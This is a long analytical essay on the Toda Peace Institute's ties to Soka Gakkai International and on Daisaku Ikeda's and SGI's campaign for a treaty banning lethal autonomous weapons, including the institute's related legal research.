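# The Toda Peace Institute, Soka Gakkai International and Daisaku Ikeda's calls to ban autonomous weapons

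## How the institute and Soka Gakkai International are connected

Soka Gakkai International (SGI) is the international association of Soka Gakkai, a Japanese lay Buddhist movement. Daisaku Ikeda (1928–2023) was its founding president and also founded the Toda Peace Institute, a small research body in Tokyo. In the last decade of his life he called for a treaty against autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. SGI has campaigned for such a treaty since 2018, and the institute has published research on these weapons. Whether that research shaped the appeals or echoed them depends partly on how closely the two bodies are tied, and little public information is available about their ties.

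### Soka Gakkai, SGI and the 1957 declaration

Soka Gakkai began in 1930 as a study group of teachers around Tsunesaburo Makiguchi, a school principal who had taken up the teachings of the 13th-century Buddhist priest Nichiren. The wartime government imprisoned Makiguchi and his associate Josei Toda (1900–58) in 1943. Makiguchi died in prison, and after the war Toda rebuilt the group as a mass movement. Ikeda succeeded him as president in 1960 and took the movement abroad. By its own count, Soka Gakkai now has 8.27 million member households in Japan and 3 million members elsewhere.

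SGI dates from 1975. Since 1983 it has had consultative status with the UN's Economic and Social Council, which gives non-governmental organisations access to UN meetings. In the Wilson Center's *Interview with Hirotsugu Terasaki* (2023), Terasaki, a Soka Gakkai official and veteran of its peace movement, said that Soka Gakkai is a religious organisation, while SGI is "more civil society-based" and works with other campaigns. He acknowledged that their activities sometimes overlap.

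SGI and the institute both trace their peace work to a speech Toda gave on 8 September 1957 to 50,000 young members at Mitsuzawa Stadium in Yokohama. He called for the abolition of nuclear weapons because they threaten humanity's right to live. He also thought that scrapping the weapons would not be enough, because the danger lay in people too. Olivier Urbain, a former director of the institute, explains in *Toward a World Free from Misery* (2016) that Toda wanted to remove the "claws hidden" in the weapons, by which he meant the desire to dominate others and the willingness to put their lives at risk.

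The movement has since applied that reasoning beyond nuclear weapons. Terasaki called nuclear weapons an "absolute evil" and rejected deterrence altogether, but he also wanted restrictions or bans on "all other inhumane weapons", though he did not mention autonomous ones. In its activity report for 2024, SGI lists its membership of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) alongside that of Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that seeks a treaty on autonomous weapons.

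### The institute and the people who have run it

Ikeda founded the institute in Toda's honour on 11 February 1996, according to the Toda Peace Institute's *History*. It was called the Toda Institute for Global Peace and Policy Research until 2017, when it took its present name. According to Urbain, it organised more than 50 international conferences and workshops and published over 40 collective works in its first twenty years. The subjects ranged from nuclear abolition and UN reform to the use of music in peacebuilding.

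The institute has had four directors. Majid Tehranian, a scholar of international communications, held the post from 1996 to 2008. Urbain succeeded him and served until 2017. While director, Urbain was also a research fellow at the music research institute of Min-On, a concert association also affiliated with Soka Gakkai. Kevin Clements, a scholar of conflict resolution at the University of Otago in New Zealand, was director from 2017 to 2025. Stein Tønnesson, a Norwegian historian who had earlier run the Peace Research Institute in Oslo, took over on 1 January 2026.

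Clements, Ikeda's partner in the 2014 dialogue in which Ikeda warned against robotic weapons, was almost certainly the institute's secretary general throughout that year. He took up the post on 1 October 2009, according to the Toda Institute's *Archive News & Announcements* (2009), and held it alongside his chair at Otago. From 2010 he led a research programme on regional peace efforts with a team of senior fellows from several countries. Takahiko Mondo, reporting on a visit to Hiroshima, called him secretary general in March 2012, and Urbain did the same in April 2016.

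Ikeda's partner in that dialogue, Clements, was a senior officer of an institute that Ikeda had founded. But Clements had headed the Peace Research Centre at the Australian National University long before he joined the institute, and the Toda Peace Institute's *Kevin Clements* lists arms control among his fields. He could therefore have brought knowledge of weapons policy to the conversation that he had gained independently of Soka Gakkai. Since January 2026 he has been honorary director, with a research fellowship on nuclear risk in Northeast Asia.

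### Money, governance and the claim of independence

The institute has no public accounts or governing documents. It describes itself without naming a funder, a board or a body that appoints the director. When the Toda Peace Institute (2026) announced Tønnesson's appointment, it gave his start date and summarized his career but did not say who had chosen him.

Outside directories do not fill the gap. On Think Tanks' *Toda Peace Institute*, an entry in an international database of policy research organisations, lists "N/A" for the business model and "No affiliation" under institutional ties. The entry draws on the institute's own website and a directory of think tanks on Asia, so "No affiliation" is weak evidence of independence. Its figures on size are more useful: thirteen staff in 2019, six in 2021 and four in 2024, with 23 publications in 2024. An institute this small would still need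 funding, though not a large budget.

The best evidence on the institute's governance dates from 1999. Tehranian (1999), in *Toda Institute Annual Report*, thanked "Chairman Einosuke Akiya" for his support, along with Ikeda, a board of directors and an international advisory council. Akiya was president of Soka Gakkai from 1981 to 2006, so the movement's serving president chaired the institute in its fourth year. Tehranian also thanked staff, editors and seven partner research centres, but no outside foundation or government. Soka Gakkai or one of its bodies probably paid for the institute then and probably still does, but this is an inference, and no later list of the board is available to test it.

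The Toda Peace Institute calls itself "independent, nonpartisan". Soka Gakkai's *Affiliated Organizations* uses the same two words for it and lists it among the movement's "affiliated secular organizations", next to the Soka schools and universities, Min-On and the Tokyo Fuji Art Museum. Two Soka Gakkai news items, *Toda Peace Institute Celebrates 25th Anniversary* and a notice of a meeting in May 2023, also describe the institute as "an affiliate of the Soka Gakkai".

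The two descriptions can both be true if "independent" refers to the research and "affiliate" to the organisation. Some evidence supports this reading. Clements and Tønnesson both made their careers in universities and institutes with no tie to Soka Gakkai. In 2020 the institute set up a council of nine international scholars to advise on its research. Tehranian used much of the 1999 report for his own long essay on global capitalism and the rise of civil society, which suggests that he was not closely supervised as director.

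One strand of the institute's work, however, was about its founder. After Urbain became director in 2008, he started a project called "Daisaku Ikeda's Philosophy of Peace". He wrote that it was meant to clarify Ikeda's ideas and make them available in secular, social-scientific terms. It produced numerous articles and three books between 2010 and 2014. An institute independent of its founder would not normally do this. It therefore seems misleading to call the institute independent, though many of its scholars do seem to work independently. When the institute agrees with a public stand Ikeda had already taken, that is weak evidence that it reached its view separately.

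### The party and the movement's reputation

Soka Gakkai's ties to a political party, Komeito, are relevant to the description of the institute as "nonpartisan". Ikeda founded Komeito in 1964, and Soka Gakkai members have been its electoral base ever since. The party governed Japan as junior partner of the conservative Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) from 1999 to October 2025, except when the LDP was in opposition. *Japan's 26-Year-Old Ruling Coalition Collapses*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes the pacifist and anti-corruption elements of Komeito's platform to its ties to Soka Gakkai. No public evidence links the institute itself to Komeito.

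Terasaki said openly that by supporting Komeito, "we try to impact on the policies of the government". When the interviewer, Michal Onderco, asked whether this had succeeded, Terasaki held up his fingers about three inches apart. He gave the party more credit as a go-between. Japanese officials had been reluctant to talk to civil society about disarmament, but Komeito brought foreign ministry staff and campaigners to the same table.

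Scholars have tended to test the movement's pacifism against what the party did in office. Benedict (2011), in *Inroads or Crossroads?*, compared Soka Gakkai's religious views with Komeito's record on nuclear disarmament, the peace clause of the constitution and the dispatch of Japanese forces on UN missions. The sharpest conflict came in 2015, when the coalition passed laws that let those forces do more alongside allies. Levi McLaughlin, in *Komeito's Soka Gakkai Protesters and Supporters* (2015), describes demonstrations that drew at least 120,000 people to the parliament building on a single day. McLaughlin reports that some Soka Gakkai adherents also protested in the name of the movement's peace teaching, rebuking Komeito in the streets and online for abandoning peace advocacy.

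McLaughlin's book *Soka Gakkai's Human Revolution* describes Soka Gakkai as a "mimetic nation", an organisation that has reproduced much of the apparatus of a modern state, including schools and media. One could count a policy institute as another part of that apparatus, which would make it a real think tank but not one independent of the movement.

Other campaigners have valued SGI as a partner. According to Terasaki, ICAN's co-founder Tilman Ruff came to Tokyo in 2007 to recruit SGI because it had many young followers, and ICAN later asked for its help in persuading Caribbean states to join the treaty banning nuclear weapons. The same interview shows how hard it can be to trace SGI's financial support. Terasaki first said that SGI had given no financial support to the Caribbean work. When Onderco replied that ICAN listed SGI as a financial sponsor, Terasaki explained that SGI mainly covered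 travel costs. He confirmed afterwards that it had also paid for some of the preparation of materials.

Komeito is now a weaker channel to government than it was. It left the coalition in October 2025 over political funding, and in January 2026 its lower-house members joined a new opposition alliance. The alliance lost heavily in February's general election and split in September. Komeito holds 49 seats in parliament, and its support base is ageing and shrinking, according to Japan Today's *Japan opposition party Komeito selects new leader after merger talks collapse*. On 24 November 2026 its new leader, Mitsunari Okamoto, ruled out supporting LDP candidates in the April 2027 local elections, as Jiji Press reported in *Komeito Not to Back LDP Candidates in Unified Local Polls* (2026).

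### The peace proposals

Ikeda promoted policies mainly through an annual essay, which SGI calls a peace proposal. He published one every 26 January, the anniversary of SGI's founding, from 1983 to 2022. The essays typically set out a few broad themes, argue for them from Buddhist humanism and then make specific requests of governments and the UN. In *Toward a New Era of Peace and Disarmament*, Ikeda (2019) asked for a group of states to promote the nuclear ban treaty, a special session of the UN General Assembly on disarmament, a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, a UN representative for water resources and a world conference of universities. This range is typical of the proposals, so a single request may reflect little specialised work.

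SGI states that the essays "serve to guide the SGI's work at the UN" and inform what local Soka Gakkai organisations do around the world. A request in a January essay could therefore become a task for SGI's staff in Geneva and New York. In describing this process, SGI gives the institute no role and does not say who helped Ikeda with research or drafting. The clearest documented link between the institute and the proposals is Ikeda's influence on the institute's work. *A Forum for Peace* (2014), the last of the three books from Urbain's project, is about his proposals to the UN. The institute's scholars could have advised Ikeda informally, which would have left few public traces.

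### Autonomous weapons and the UN talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes respect for the law of armed conflict, defines autonomous weapons systems as weapons that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. After a person activates the system, its sensors scan for anything that matches a stored target profile, such as a heat signature, shape or speed, and a match triggers the strike. The user does not choose the specific target and may not know exactly when or where the weapon will fire. Some ship-mounted guns that shoot down incoming missiles already meet this definition, but a drone whose pilot chooses each target from a screen does not. Most of the controversy is about systems designed to target people. Critics doubt that such weapons can reliably distinguish civilians from combatants, as international humanitarian law requires of attackers,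 and many object in principle to letting a machine decide to kill.

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular arms, such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Since 2017, the talks have been led by a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which is made up of government delegations, though non-governmental organisations may attend. The CCW works by consensus, so one state can block a text that nearly all the others accept. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign launched in 2013, has pressed throughout the talks for a legally binding instrument, the UN's term for a treaty or protocol rather than a political declaration.

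Supporters of a treaty differ on how much it should forbid. In 2019 Ikeda wanted one "comprehensively prohibiting the development and use" of lethal autonomous weapons. Since 2021 the ICRC has recommended a treaty that would ban systems that target people and systems whose effects the user cannot adequately predict. It would regulate the rest by limiting their targets and where and how long they operate, and by requiring human supervision. How much the two positions differ in practice depends on how autonomous weapons are defined. If a total ban covered every weapon that meets the ICRC's description, navies would have to give up the automatic mode of their missile-defence guns, which the ICRC's proposal would let them keep within limits.

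## From 2014 to early 2019: Ikeda's warning and his proposal for a ban

### The 2014 dialogue with Clements

The earliest warning by Ikeda that SGI cites comes from a long exchange with Clements about peacebuilding. Routledge published the exchange in English in 2019 as Clements and Ikeda's *Toward a Century of Peace*, which also covers nuclear disarmament, refugees and recovery from natural disasters. The conversation was already under way in January 2014, when Ikeda (2014) called it "ongoing" in *Value Creation for Global Change*. He later wrote that he and Clements had discussed the UN's first informal meeting of experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), held in Geneva that May. This is consistent with SGI's dating of the passage on robotic weapons to 2014.

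Soka Gakkai International's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) quotes Ikeda's warning that robotic weapons, once ordered to attack, go on killing automatically, "with no possibility of pangs of conscience or remorse". He compared them with nuclear weapons because he thought possessing either rested on "the cold logic of the utter and complete annihilation of assumed enemies", including civilians. In his *2019 Peace Proposal*, Ikeda wrote that he had urged a complete ban before any atrocity could take place, with a framework to stop countries from developing or deploying the weapons.

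According to Ikeda's summary, Clements discussed how to achieve a ban. He referred to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, as the coalition was then called, and stressed that the UN, diplomats and civil society needed to work together more closely. Ikeda did not credit him with any analysis of the weapons themselves.

Neither man's argument was new to campaigners. The coalition had started in London in April 2013, and most of its founding groups had already helped to win the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. On 12 May 2014 Common Dreams (2014) published a statement by Nobel Peace laureates calling for a pre-emptive ban. In the same article Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch urged governments to act "before it is too late", which is close to Ikeda's point about atrocities. SGI has since written that few people saw the need for urgent regulation in 2014. That may be true of governments,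 but the campaign had been arguing for it for a year.

### Drones and killer robots in the peace proposals

Ikeda took up the subject in stages in his annual peace proposals. The 2013 proposal, *Compassion, Wisdom and Courage*, mentions neither drones nor robotic weapons. Its section on weapons is about nuclear arms and the habit of mind that Ikeda thought sustained them, which was to treat everyone on the opposing side as the enemy, whatever the differences among them.

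Ikeda first raised the subject of drones in January 2014. He objected that a drone strike is an execution without trial, and that those who order it accept the deaths of bystanders in advance. He traced drones and nuclear weapons to the same "eliminationist attitude", a willingness to use any means to remove people labelled as enemies. He did not mention weapons that select their own targets.

LAWS first appear the following January, in *A Shared Pledge for a More Humane Future* (Ikeda, 2015). Ikeda noted that the UN had begun to debate "killer robots" and warned that the world stood at the threshold of "the full-scale automation of war". The two-sentence warning follows a passage in which he argues that the purpose of war has shifted from making an opponent give in to eliminating the opponent.

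Ikeda himself developed the idea running through these essays from a 1957 speech in which Toda said that the danger of nuclear weapons lay in the people willing to use them. Ikeda applied it to drones after a 2013 inquiry for the UN Human Rights Council, and then to autonomous weapons after the Geneva meeting of 2014. These events at the UN seem to have prompted him to write when he did.

### SGI joins the campaign

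SGI joined the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2018, when the campaign was growing quickly. It had more than 60 member organisations in April 2018, and in January 2019 Ikeda put the number at 89, in 51 countries.

In its April 2018 statement to the Geneva talks, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the coalition SGI was joining, asked states to negotiate a ban treaty without delay and to adopt national laws against fully autonomous weapons. It also asked them to specify the human control they would require over the selection of targets and over each individual attack, and it wanted any system that operated without such control to be illegal. The campaign thought that nothing short of new international law would be effective or lasting.

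In October 2018 SGI representatives submitted two statements to the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. In its own statement, dated 17 October, SGI warned of the military threat from LAWS and argued that using them would conflict with the right to life and with human dignity, autonomy and responsibility. It also returned to nuclear weapons, a longstanding concern, urging governments to support the treaty banning them and asking those not yet able to join to name specific prohibitions they could accept.

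The other statement came from Faith Communities Concerned about Nuclear Weapons, and fourteen groups and individuals endorsed it, among them Christians, Muslims, Hindus and Buddhists. It called for "substantive discussions" on a legally binding instrument to prohibit LAWS. This was weaker than the campaign's request for negotiations, since states had already been discussing the weapons for four years. The group's members had come together over nuclear weapons, and may have found it easier to agree on a cautious sentence about a newer issue.

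Ikeda's proposals are meant to guide SGI's work at the UN, but SGI began some of its work on autonomous weapons before he argued for a treaty in January 2019. By then it had joined the campaign and addressed the First Committee, and he cited both October statements.

### The case for a ban in the 2019 proposal

The 2019 proposal covered disarmament in general, and a ban on LAWS was one of its five requests. Ikeda introduced his argument early on, in a passage about the Geneva Conventions of 1949. He recalled that the states that drafted them hoped governments would never have to apply them, and argued that anyone who forgot this would end up accepting whatever did not break the letter of the law. He thought LAWS put the "animating spirit" of international humanitarian law at risk, even before anyone had shown that they violated a particular rule.

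Ikeda begins the section on LAWS with security, writing that several countries are developing the weapons but none has deployed them. He reports a growing concern that military deployment would have an impact "equivalent to that of the advent of nuclear weapons". He gives no source or argument for this comparison, and at the end of the section he calls the two kinds of weapon "different in nature". More specifically, he argues that LAWS lower the threshold for military action because they allow a country to fight without direct human intervention. He does not explain the connection, but the usual reasoning is that leaders who risk fewer of their own soldiers will meet less resistance at home when they go to war.

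He then considers what is new about LAWS, since automatic weapons such as the V-1 flying bombs of the Second World War and anti-personnel landmines have long worked without an operator. His answer comes from the disarmament agenda that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, published in May 2018, which warns that artificial intelligence may cause the weapons to perform "unanticipated or unexplainable actions". This helps to explain how Ikeda could say that nobody had deployed LAWS, although some naval guns already fit the Red Cross's broad definition of an autonomous weapon. He seems to have had in mind only weapons that rely on AI. But he offers no definition, so it is unclear how much his "comprehensive" ban would cover.

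Ikeda wrote that drones had already created a "physical disconnect", because the people who direct an attack are not in the same place as the people it hits. Fully autonomous weapons, he argued, would add an "ethical disconnect" by completely isolating whoever starts the attack from the fighting. In some ways the ethical disconnect worried him more than the military threat.

He illustrates the point with the memoirs of Richard von Weizsäcker, the first president of reunified Germany, whom he had met in 1991. Weizsäcker took part in the siege of Leningrad as a young infantryman. He returned in 1973 as a West German member of parliament and visited the cemetery for the siege's victims. At a banquet that evening, he told his Soviet hosts that he had been one of the besiegers. The room fell silent, but the mood slowly warmed. Ikeda had a similar experience a year later, when he told the Soviet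 premier, Alexei Kosygin, that he had visited the same cemetery. Kosygin replied that he had been in the city during the siege, and a frank conversation followed.

In the other story, Weizsäcker's column was marching silently at night when the men sensed another silent column coming the other way and realised it was Russian. Both sides kept calm and felt their way past each other, and nobody was hurt. Weizsäcker wrote that they were supposed to kill each other but would rather have embraced.

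Ikeda uses the banquet story to ask whether wars fought by machines would leave any room for remorse, or for the resolve to work for peace that can grow out of it. He uses the night march story to ask whether anything in such a war could make someone hold off from attacking, "even for a moment". He accepts that the legal questions matter, including the protection of civilians and the duty to check new weapons against existing law, but he considers the ethical disconnect more important.

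Finally, he asks for a conference to negotiate a treaty, and for states and campaigners to work together towards an early ban on developing and using LAWS. He had some grounds for thinking support was growing. In February 2018 Japan said it did not intend to develop fully autonomous weapons. At the Geneva meeting that April, most participating states agreed that people should keep control over weapons, and 26 called for a total ban. In September the European Parliament called for negotiations on a prohibition.

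He did not say whether the conference should take place under the CCW, which decides by consensus. This omission was important because the nuclear ban treaty, which he held up as a forerunner for disarmament law, came out of a UN conference that could decide by vote.

SGI's summaries of the proposal focus on its more conventional arguments. A synopsis in Ikeda's name keeps the call for a treaty and the warnings about a lower threshold for military action and the danger to humanitarian law, but leaves out Weizsäcker and the ethical disconnect. SGI's press release, which Ikeda's website adapted as *2019 Peace Proposal Calls for Urgent Action Toward Disarmament* (2019), includes the request for a conference but also omits the ethical argument.

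### The April 2019 interview

Three months later Ikeda returned to the subject in an interview with the journalist Ramesh Jaura, which appeared in full as IDN-InDepthNews' *Eminent Buddhist Leader Urges Halt to Nuclear Weapons and Killer Robots* (2019). The Geneva talks had resumed in March and, by Ikeda's account, had made no concrete progress, but he found some encouragement in them. The Red Cross had told delegates that the law requires human control when a weapon is designed, when someone activates it and while it operates. Human Rights Watch had argued that the people who wrote the law never had in mind a machine that makes life-and-death decisions.

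In the interview, Ikeda replied to the main argument against a ban, that better targeting would reduce civilian casualties. Some states held this view, and the proposal had not addressed it. Ikeda said that the argument reminded him of attempts to develop "clean" and "smart" nuclear weapons, and that it was dangerous to distinguish "good" LAWS from "bad" ones. In 2013 he had similarly written that there were no "good" or "bad" nuclear weapons depending on who owned them.

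This reply is not convincing as it stands. Any nuclear weapon used on a city will kill many civilians, but whether an autonomous weapon would kill more or fewer civilians than a soldier is a factual question that the comparison does not answer. Ikeda could have given a better reply using the UN agenda's warning about unexplainable actions, since a weapon that is accurate in tests may still do something unexpected in a war.

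His argument for banning weapons that do not yet exist was stronger. He pointed out that states had prohibited blinding lasers under a CCW protocol before anyone had deployed them. The precedent shows that such a ban is possible, even in a forum that works by consensus. It may be hard to apply to autonomous weapons, though, because engineers can add autonomy to many kinds of weapon, often through software, whereas a blinding laser is a specific device with a specific effect.

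Ikeda also extended his point about remorse, saying that autonomous weapons could "drastically limit possibilities for post-conflict reconciliation between former enemies". He had implied this in the proposal through the story of the banquet, and in the interview he gave it as a reason for the ban. Soka Gakkai's American newspaper included the passage in its excerpt, Jaura's *Buddhist Leader Urges Halt to Nuclear and AI Weapons*.

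### Do soldiers' emotions protect civilians?

Ikeda's ethical argument depends on the idea that feelings restrain soldiers. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin, who spoke at the May 2014 Geneva meeting that Ikeda and Clements discussed, has long argued that feelings often make soldiers less restrained. Soldiers commit atrocities out of fear, anger and a desire for revenge, and may shoot too early because they want to survive. Because a machine has no life to protect, its designers could make it hold fire until it had identified its target with certainty, even if the enemy destroyed it first. Arkin does not claim that existing weapons can do this reliably, but he thinks future ones might follow the laws of war better than people do, in which case a ban could lead to more civilian deaths.

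Ikeda's example partly supports Arkin. The men besieging Leningrad had consciences, and some, like Weizsäcker, were later troubled by what they had done, but the siege still lasted more than two years and killed a vast number of people. Fear as well as fellow feeling seems to have prevented a killing on the night march. Weizsäcker says the men on both sides worried chiefly about their own survival, and a single shot in the dark would have endangered everyone. This complicates both Arkin's view and Ikeda's.

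Human Rights Watch has pointed out in reply to Arkin that a machine without anger would also lack compassion. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on civilians, and a ruler who wants a massacre has to take that into account, but autonomous weapons would not refuse. This is a strong reply, because many of the worst atrocities have resulted from policy rather than from soldiers losing control. Armies can also use training and punishment to keep soldiers' anger in check. Arkin is also comparing real soldiers with a machine that nobody has yet built.

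The argument from hesitation is therefore strongest when applied to the deliberate killing of civilians. It is much weaker as a prediction about ordinary combat, because nobody knows how often soldiers spare civilians out of pity or kill them in panic.

Ikeda's argument from remorse does not depend on casualty figures, but he overstates it. A commander who sends out autonomous weapons has still made a decision, can find out what they did and may come to regret it. But soldiers would largely lose the experience of being on the battlefield and facing each other, which allowed Weizsäcker to speak as he did in 1973.

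### The sources of the proposal

Two of the eight notes in the section on LAWS cite Weizsäcker's memoirs. The others cite the UN disarmament agenda, an Amnesty International article on the Geneva talks, the campaign's membership page, the two October 2018 statements and the dialogue with Clements. The list of works cited for the whole proposal includes a press release from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute but no publication by Ikeda's own Toda Peace Institute.

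He also introduces Clements only as an "eminent peace scholar", although Clements was then the institute's director, and the passage does not mention the institute. SGI disclosed Clements's post elsewhere, in its notice *English Edition of Clements-Ikeda Dialogue Published*.

In his 2015 proposal, by contrast, Ikeda named the institute, described a conference of its senior research fellows in Istanbul in August 2014 and linked it to one of his main themes, the "rehumanization" of politics. He named Clements as the organiser and gave his title. The conference took place only three months after the first UN meeting on LAWS, but the topics Ikeda listed were the wars in Syria, Iraq and Ukraine, the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, tensions in East Asia and the strengthening of the UN. In his warning about LAWS, several pages later, he mentioned neither the institute nor Clements.

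Ikeda credited the institute when he drew on its work in 2015 but did not credit it in 2019, which is some evidence that it did not supply the case for a ban. The evidence is not conclusive, because a colleague's advice often goes unrecorded. It is also unclear whether the institute had published anything on autonomous weapons by January 2019.

The institute's only visible link to the proposal is Clements, and the only contribution Ikeda recorded from him was a reference to the campaign. Ikeda took most of his facts about the weapons and the talks from the UN and from campaigners. He based his ethical argument on Weizsäcker's memoirs and his own long-standing objections to nuclear weapons.

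## From late 2019 to 2023: the institute's research and SGI's campaigning

### From campaigner to researcher

In October 2019, nine months after Ikeda proposed a treaty on LAWS, Kimiaki Kawai became the institute's research fellow for emerging technologies, peace and security. He had been SGI's Director of Peace and Human Rights and had led the Soka Gakkai Peace Committee. He had worked to abolish nuclear weapons since the early 1990s, mainly in public outreach and education, and had attended the 2017 conferences where states negotiated the nuclear ban treaty.

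A year later, the institute published Kawai's *Emerging Technologies Challenge International Humanitarian Law* (2020) as Policy Brief No. 95. In it, Kawai asked whether the law of armed conflict is adequate for new kinds of weapons. By then Kawai had spoken about LAWS at international conferences and was studying for a doctorate at Nagasaki University.

Kawai brought expertise from SGI to the institute. He left SGI about a year after it joined the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and he was probably familiar with the campaign's arguments before he wrote about autonomous weapons as a researcher.

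### What the law requires of a new weapon

Kawai starts from two rules of international humanitarian law (IHL) that the International Court of Justice called "cardinal" in 1996. Under the rule of distinction, armed forces may attack only combatants and military objects. The second rule forbids weapons that cause combatants more suffering than a legitimate military goal requires.

A weapon that by its nature cannot comply with both rules is illegal. Any other weapon is legal, but its users must still follow the rules on how to attack. For example, they may not cause harm to civilians that is excessive in relation to the military advantage they expect.

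On this test, an autonomous weapon is not illegal merely because no person chose the target. Its opponents would have to show that it could never distinguish properly, and Kawai treats that as an open question. In discussing drones, he notes that precise weapons may help attackers to spare civilians, and he cites the military lawyer Michael Schmitt, who saw no scientific basis for assuming that people always perceive more reliably than machines. But he also cites an American drone strike that killed 30 pine nut farm workers in Afghanistan in September 2019. People controlled that drone, so human control does not guarantee distinction either.

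### Who answers for a machine's violation?

IHL places duties on states, which are liable for violations, while international criminal law allows courts to try individual soldiers and commanders. Kawai thinks drones fit this system because a person operates them, and investigators can in principle find out who was responsible. With LAWS, it is unclear who would be responsible. He cites a 2014 report in which the Red Cross warned that the weapons' unpredictability could make it hard to convict the people who programmed or deployed them.

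The gap is narrower than it may sound, because a state could still owe compensation when its commander's weapon unexpectedly kills civilians, even though the commander may lack the intent or knowledge that most war crimes require. Kawai relies on the principle, which the GGE in Geneva adopted in 2019, that people must remain responsible because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". This rules out blaming the weapon but does not settle whether the programmer, the commander or someone else should be held responsible for what it does.

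Kawai asks what would happen if fully autonomous weapons became widespread, and adds that it is important to avoid being "either too alarmist or too speculative". He takes the warning from a chapter by Anja Kaspersen and Chris King in a 2019 book on AI and nuclear risk from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The advice is sensible because his paper also considers genetically modified "super soldiers" and nuclear weapons small enough to blur the line between conventional arms and weapons of mass destruction.

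These more speculative cases help explain what troubles him about autonomy. The law assumes that combatants are human and that weapons are the instruments they use. A machine that picks targets by what he calls an "enemy algorithm" takes over part of the combatant's role. If a soldier controls drones through a brain implant, lawyers might have to decide whether the soldier has become part of a weapon.

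### Three grounds for regulation

International law already has provisions for unfamiliar weapons. Under the Martens Clause, which appears in several treaties, people remain protected by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" even where no specific rule applies. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether a new weapon would break international law. Kawai values both but points out that each state does its own review, and that the United States, India, Pakistan and Israel have not joined the protocol. He also worries that technology may outpace existing treaties and export controls.

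Kawai then groups the possible reasons for new rules under three headings, one of which is lack of military necessity. States can reasonably give up a weapon they do not need, but they disagree about how to judge need. The United States has argued that a weapon causing great suffering is not prohibited if it is necessary to accomplish the mission. Kawai replies that almost any weapon would meet that standard. He also describes an alternative, which is to ask which of a weapon's effects bring a military benefit and whether another weapon could achieve the same benefit with less suffering. Lack of necessity seems a weak argument for new rules on autonomous weapons, since armed forces have obvious reasons to want weapons that can react faster than a person or keep working when an enemy jams radio links.

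The humanitarian and human rights argument is stronger. Here Kawai discusses the loss of human decision and responsibility, and argues that human rights law should help determine whether a weapon is legal. This brings him closest to Ikeda's concern with dignity, although he keeps to legal language and does not discuss remorse or reconciliation.

His remaining argument is about risk management and draws on sociologists such as Ulrich Beck and Anthony Giddens, who study the dangers modern societies create for themselves. He argues that IHL works mainly after the fact, because courts deal with violations that have already occurred and often order compensation, and that this is a poor way to handle a technology whose potential damage nobody can estimate in advance. The argument supports acting early, but it does not show whether states should ban a weapon, restrict it or test it more carefully.

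### An open question and a call for a ban

Kawai does not choose between these options, but asks whether states should regulate such weapons at all, "in some cases preemptively", and how much they should give up to prevent a harm that has not yet happened. This second question matters because much of the technology also has civilian uses. Image-recognition software, for example, could help a drone find earthquake survivors or find people to attack.

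Ikeda had already answered the main question by calling for a comprehensive ban, and had cited the ban on blinding lasers as a precedent. Kawai lists the laser ban among other arms agreements but does not present it as a precedent, and he describes such agreements as having been "rather reactive". The brief does not mention that the institute's founder wanted a ban.

The brief does not mention Ikeda in its text or its 98 footnotes. SGI appears only in the author note, which gives Kawai's former post. Kawai defends the role of campaigners in security policy against a critic who called them accountable to no one, and he lists the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots among the relevant networks. He does not say that SGI belonged to the campaign, which would have been useful to readers.

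The final paragraph sounds most like the movement. Kawai writes that more destructive weapons may deepen fear instead of relieving it, and he traces this to "the unspoken logic of hostile confrontation". Ikeda had said much the same about nuclear weapons for decades, but Kawai cites a Japanese book on the politics of security.

The brief came out 21 months after Ikeda called for a treaty, so it cannot have been a source for his call. In it, a former SGI official working at an institute that Ikeda founded left open a question on which both Ikeda and SGI had taken a public position. That supports the view that the institute's researchers had some freedom, though there was less pressure to take a side in a paper subtitled "Mapping the Issues".

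### AI and nuclear weapons in the 2020 proposal

By the time the brief appeared, Ikeda had turned to the danger of nuclear weapons. *Toward Our Shared Future* (Ikeda, 2020) addressed the conference due to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) that April and May. Under this treaty, most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament.

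He wanted the conference's final statement to include two agreements, one to start disarmament negotiations among several nuclear powers and one to hold deliberations on "the convergence of new technologies including artificial intelligence (AI) and nuclear weapons". He hoped states would jointly recognize the threat from cyberattacks on nuclear weapons systems and from the use of AI to operate those systems, and would "begin deliberations on the development of a prohibition regime". For cyberattacks, he wanted immediate action under the NPT to prohibit them.

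Ikeda's reasoning about AI relies on the same SIPRI book that Kawai later cited. According to Ikeda, the book lists some reasons AI appeals to nuclear-armed states, including that machines do not get tired or afraid and can operate in deep water or polar regions. But deterrence depends on how each side reads the other's intentions, which are harder to read when the other side relies on opaque systems. Ikeda adds that American and Soviet officials learned to predict each other partly by meeting in person.

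Ikeda also recalled Cold War false alarms, when computers reported incoming missiles and the people watching the screens judged the reports wrong. He also cited the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, in which Kennedy and Khrushchev had thirteen days to deliberate. He feared that the pursuit of speed would leave future leaders far less time. He thought it unlikely that any state would soon let a machine make the final decision to launch, but he concluded that AI "can only encourage" the pre-emptive use of nuclear weapons.

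"Only" is too strong, because better analysis of warning data might also expose a false alarm sooner and give leaders more time. Still, the false alarms support Ikeda's belief in human hesitation better than the wartime stories in his 2019 proposal did. In these cases a person rightly doubted the machine, whose mistake could have led to a nuclear war. People may not always be right to doubt it, but when a single error could be catastrophic, there is a good case for keeping a person who can stop the process.

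In the 2020 proposal, Ikeda mentions LAWS only in his account of a March 2019 conference in Berlin, which discussed killer robots and the effects of new technology on nuclear and other weapons. He quotes a declaration by the German, Dutch and Swedish foreign ministers about the need for a "shared understanding" of how technology may change warfare. He does not repeat his request for a treaty on LAWS.

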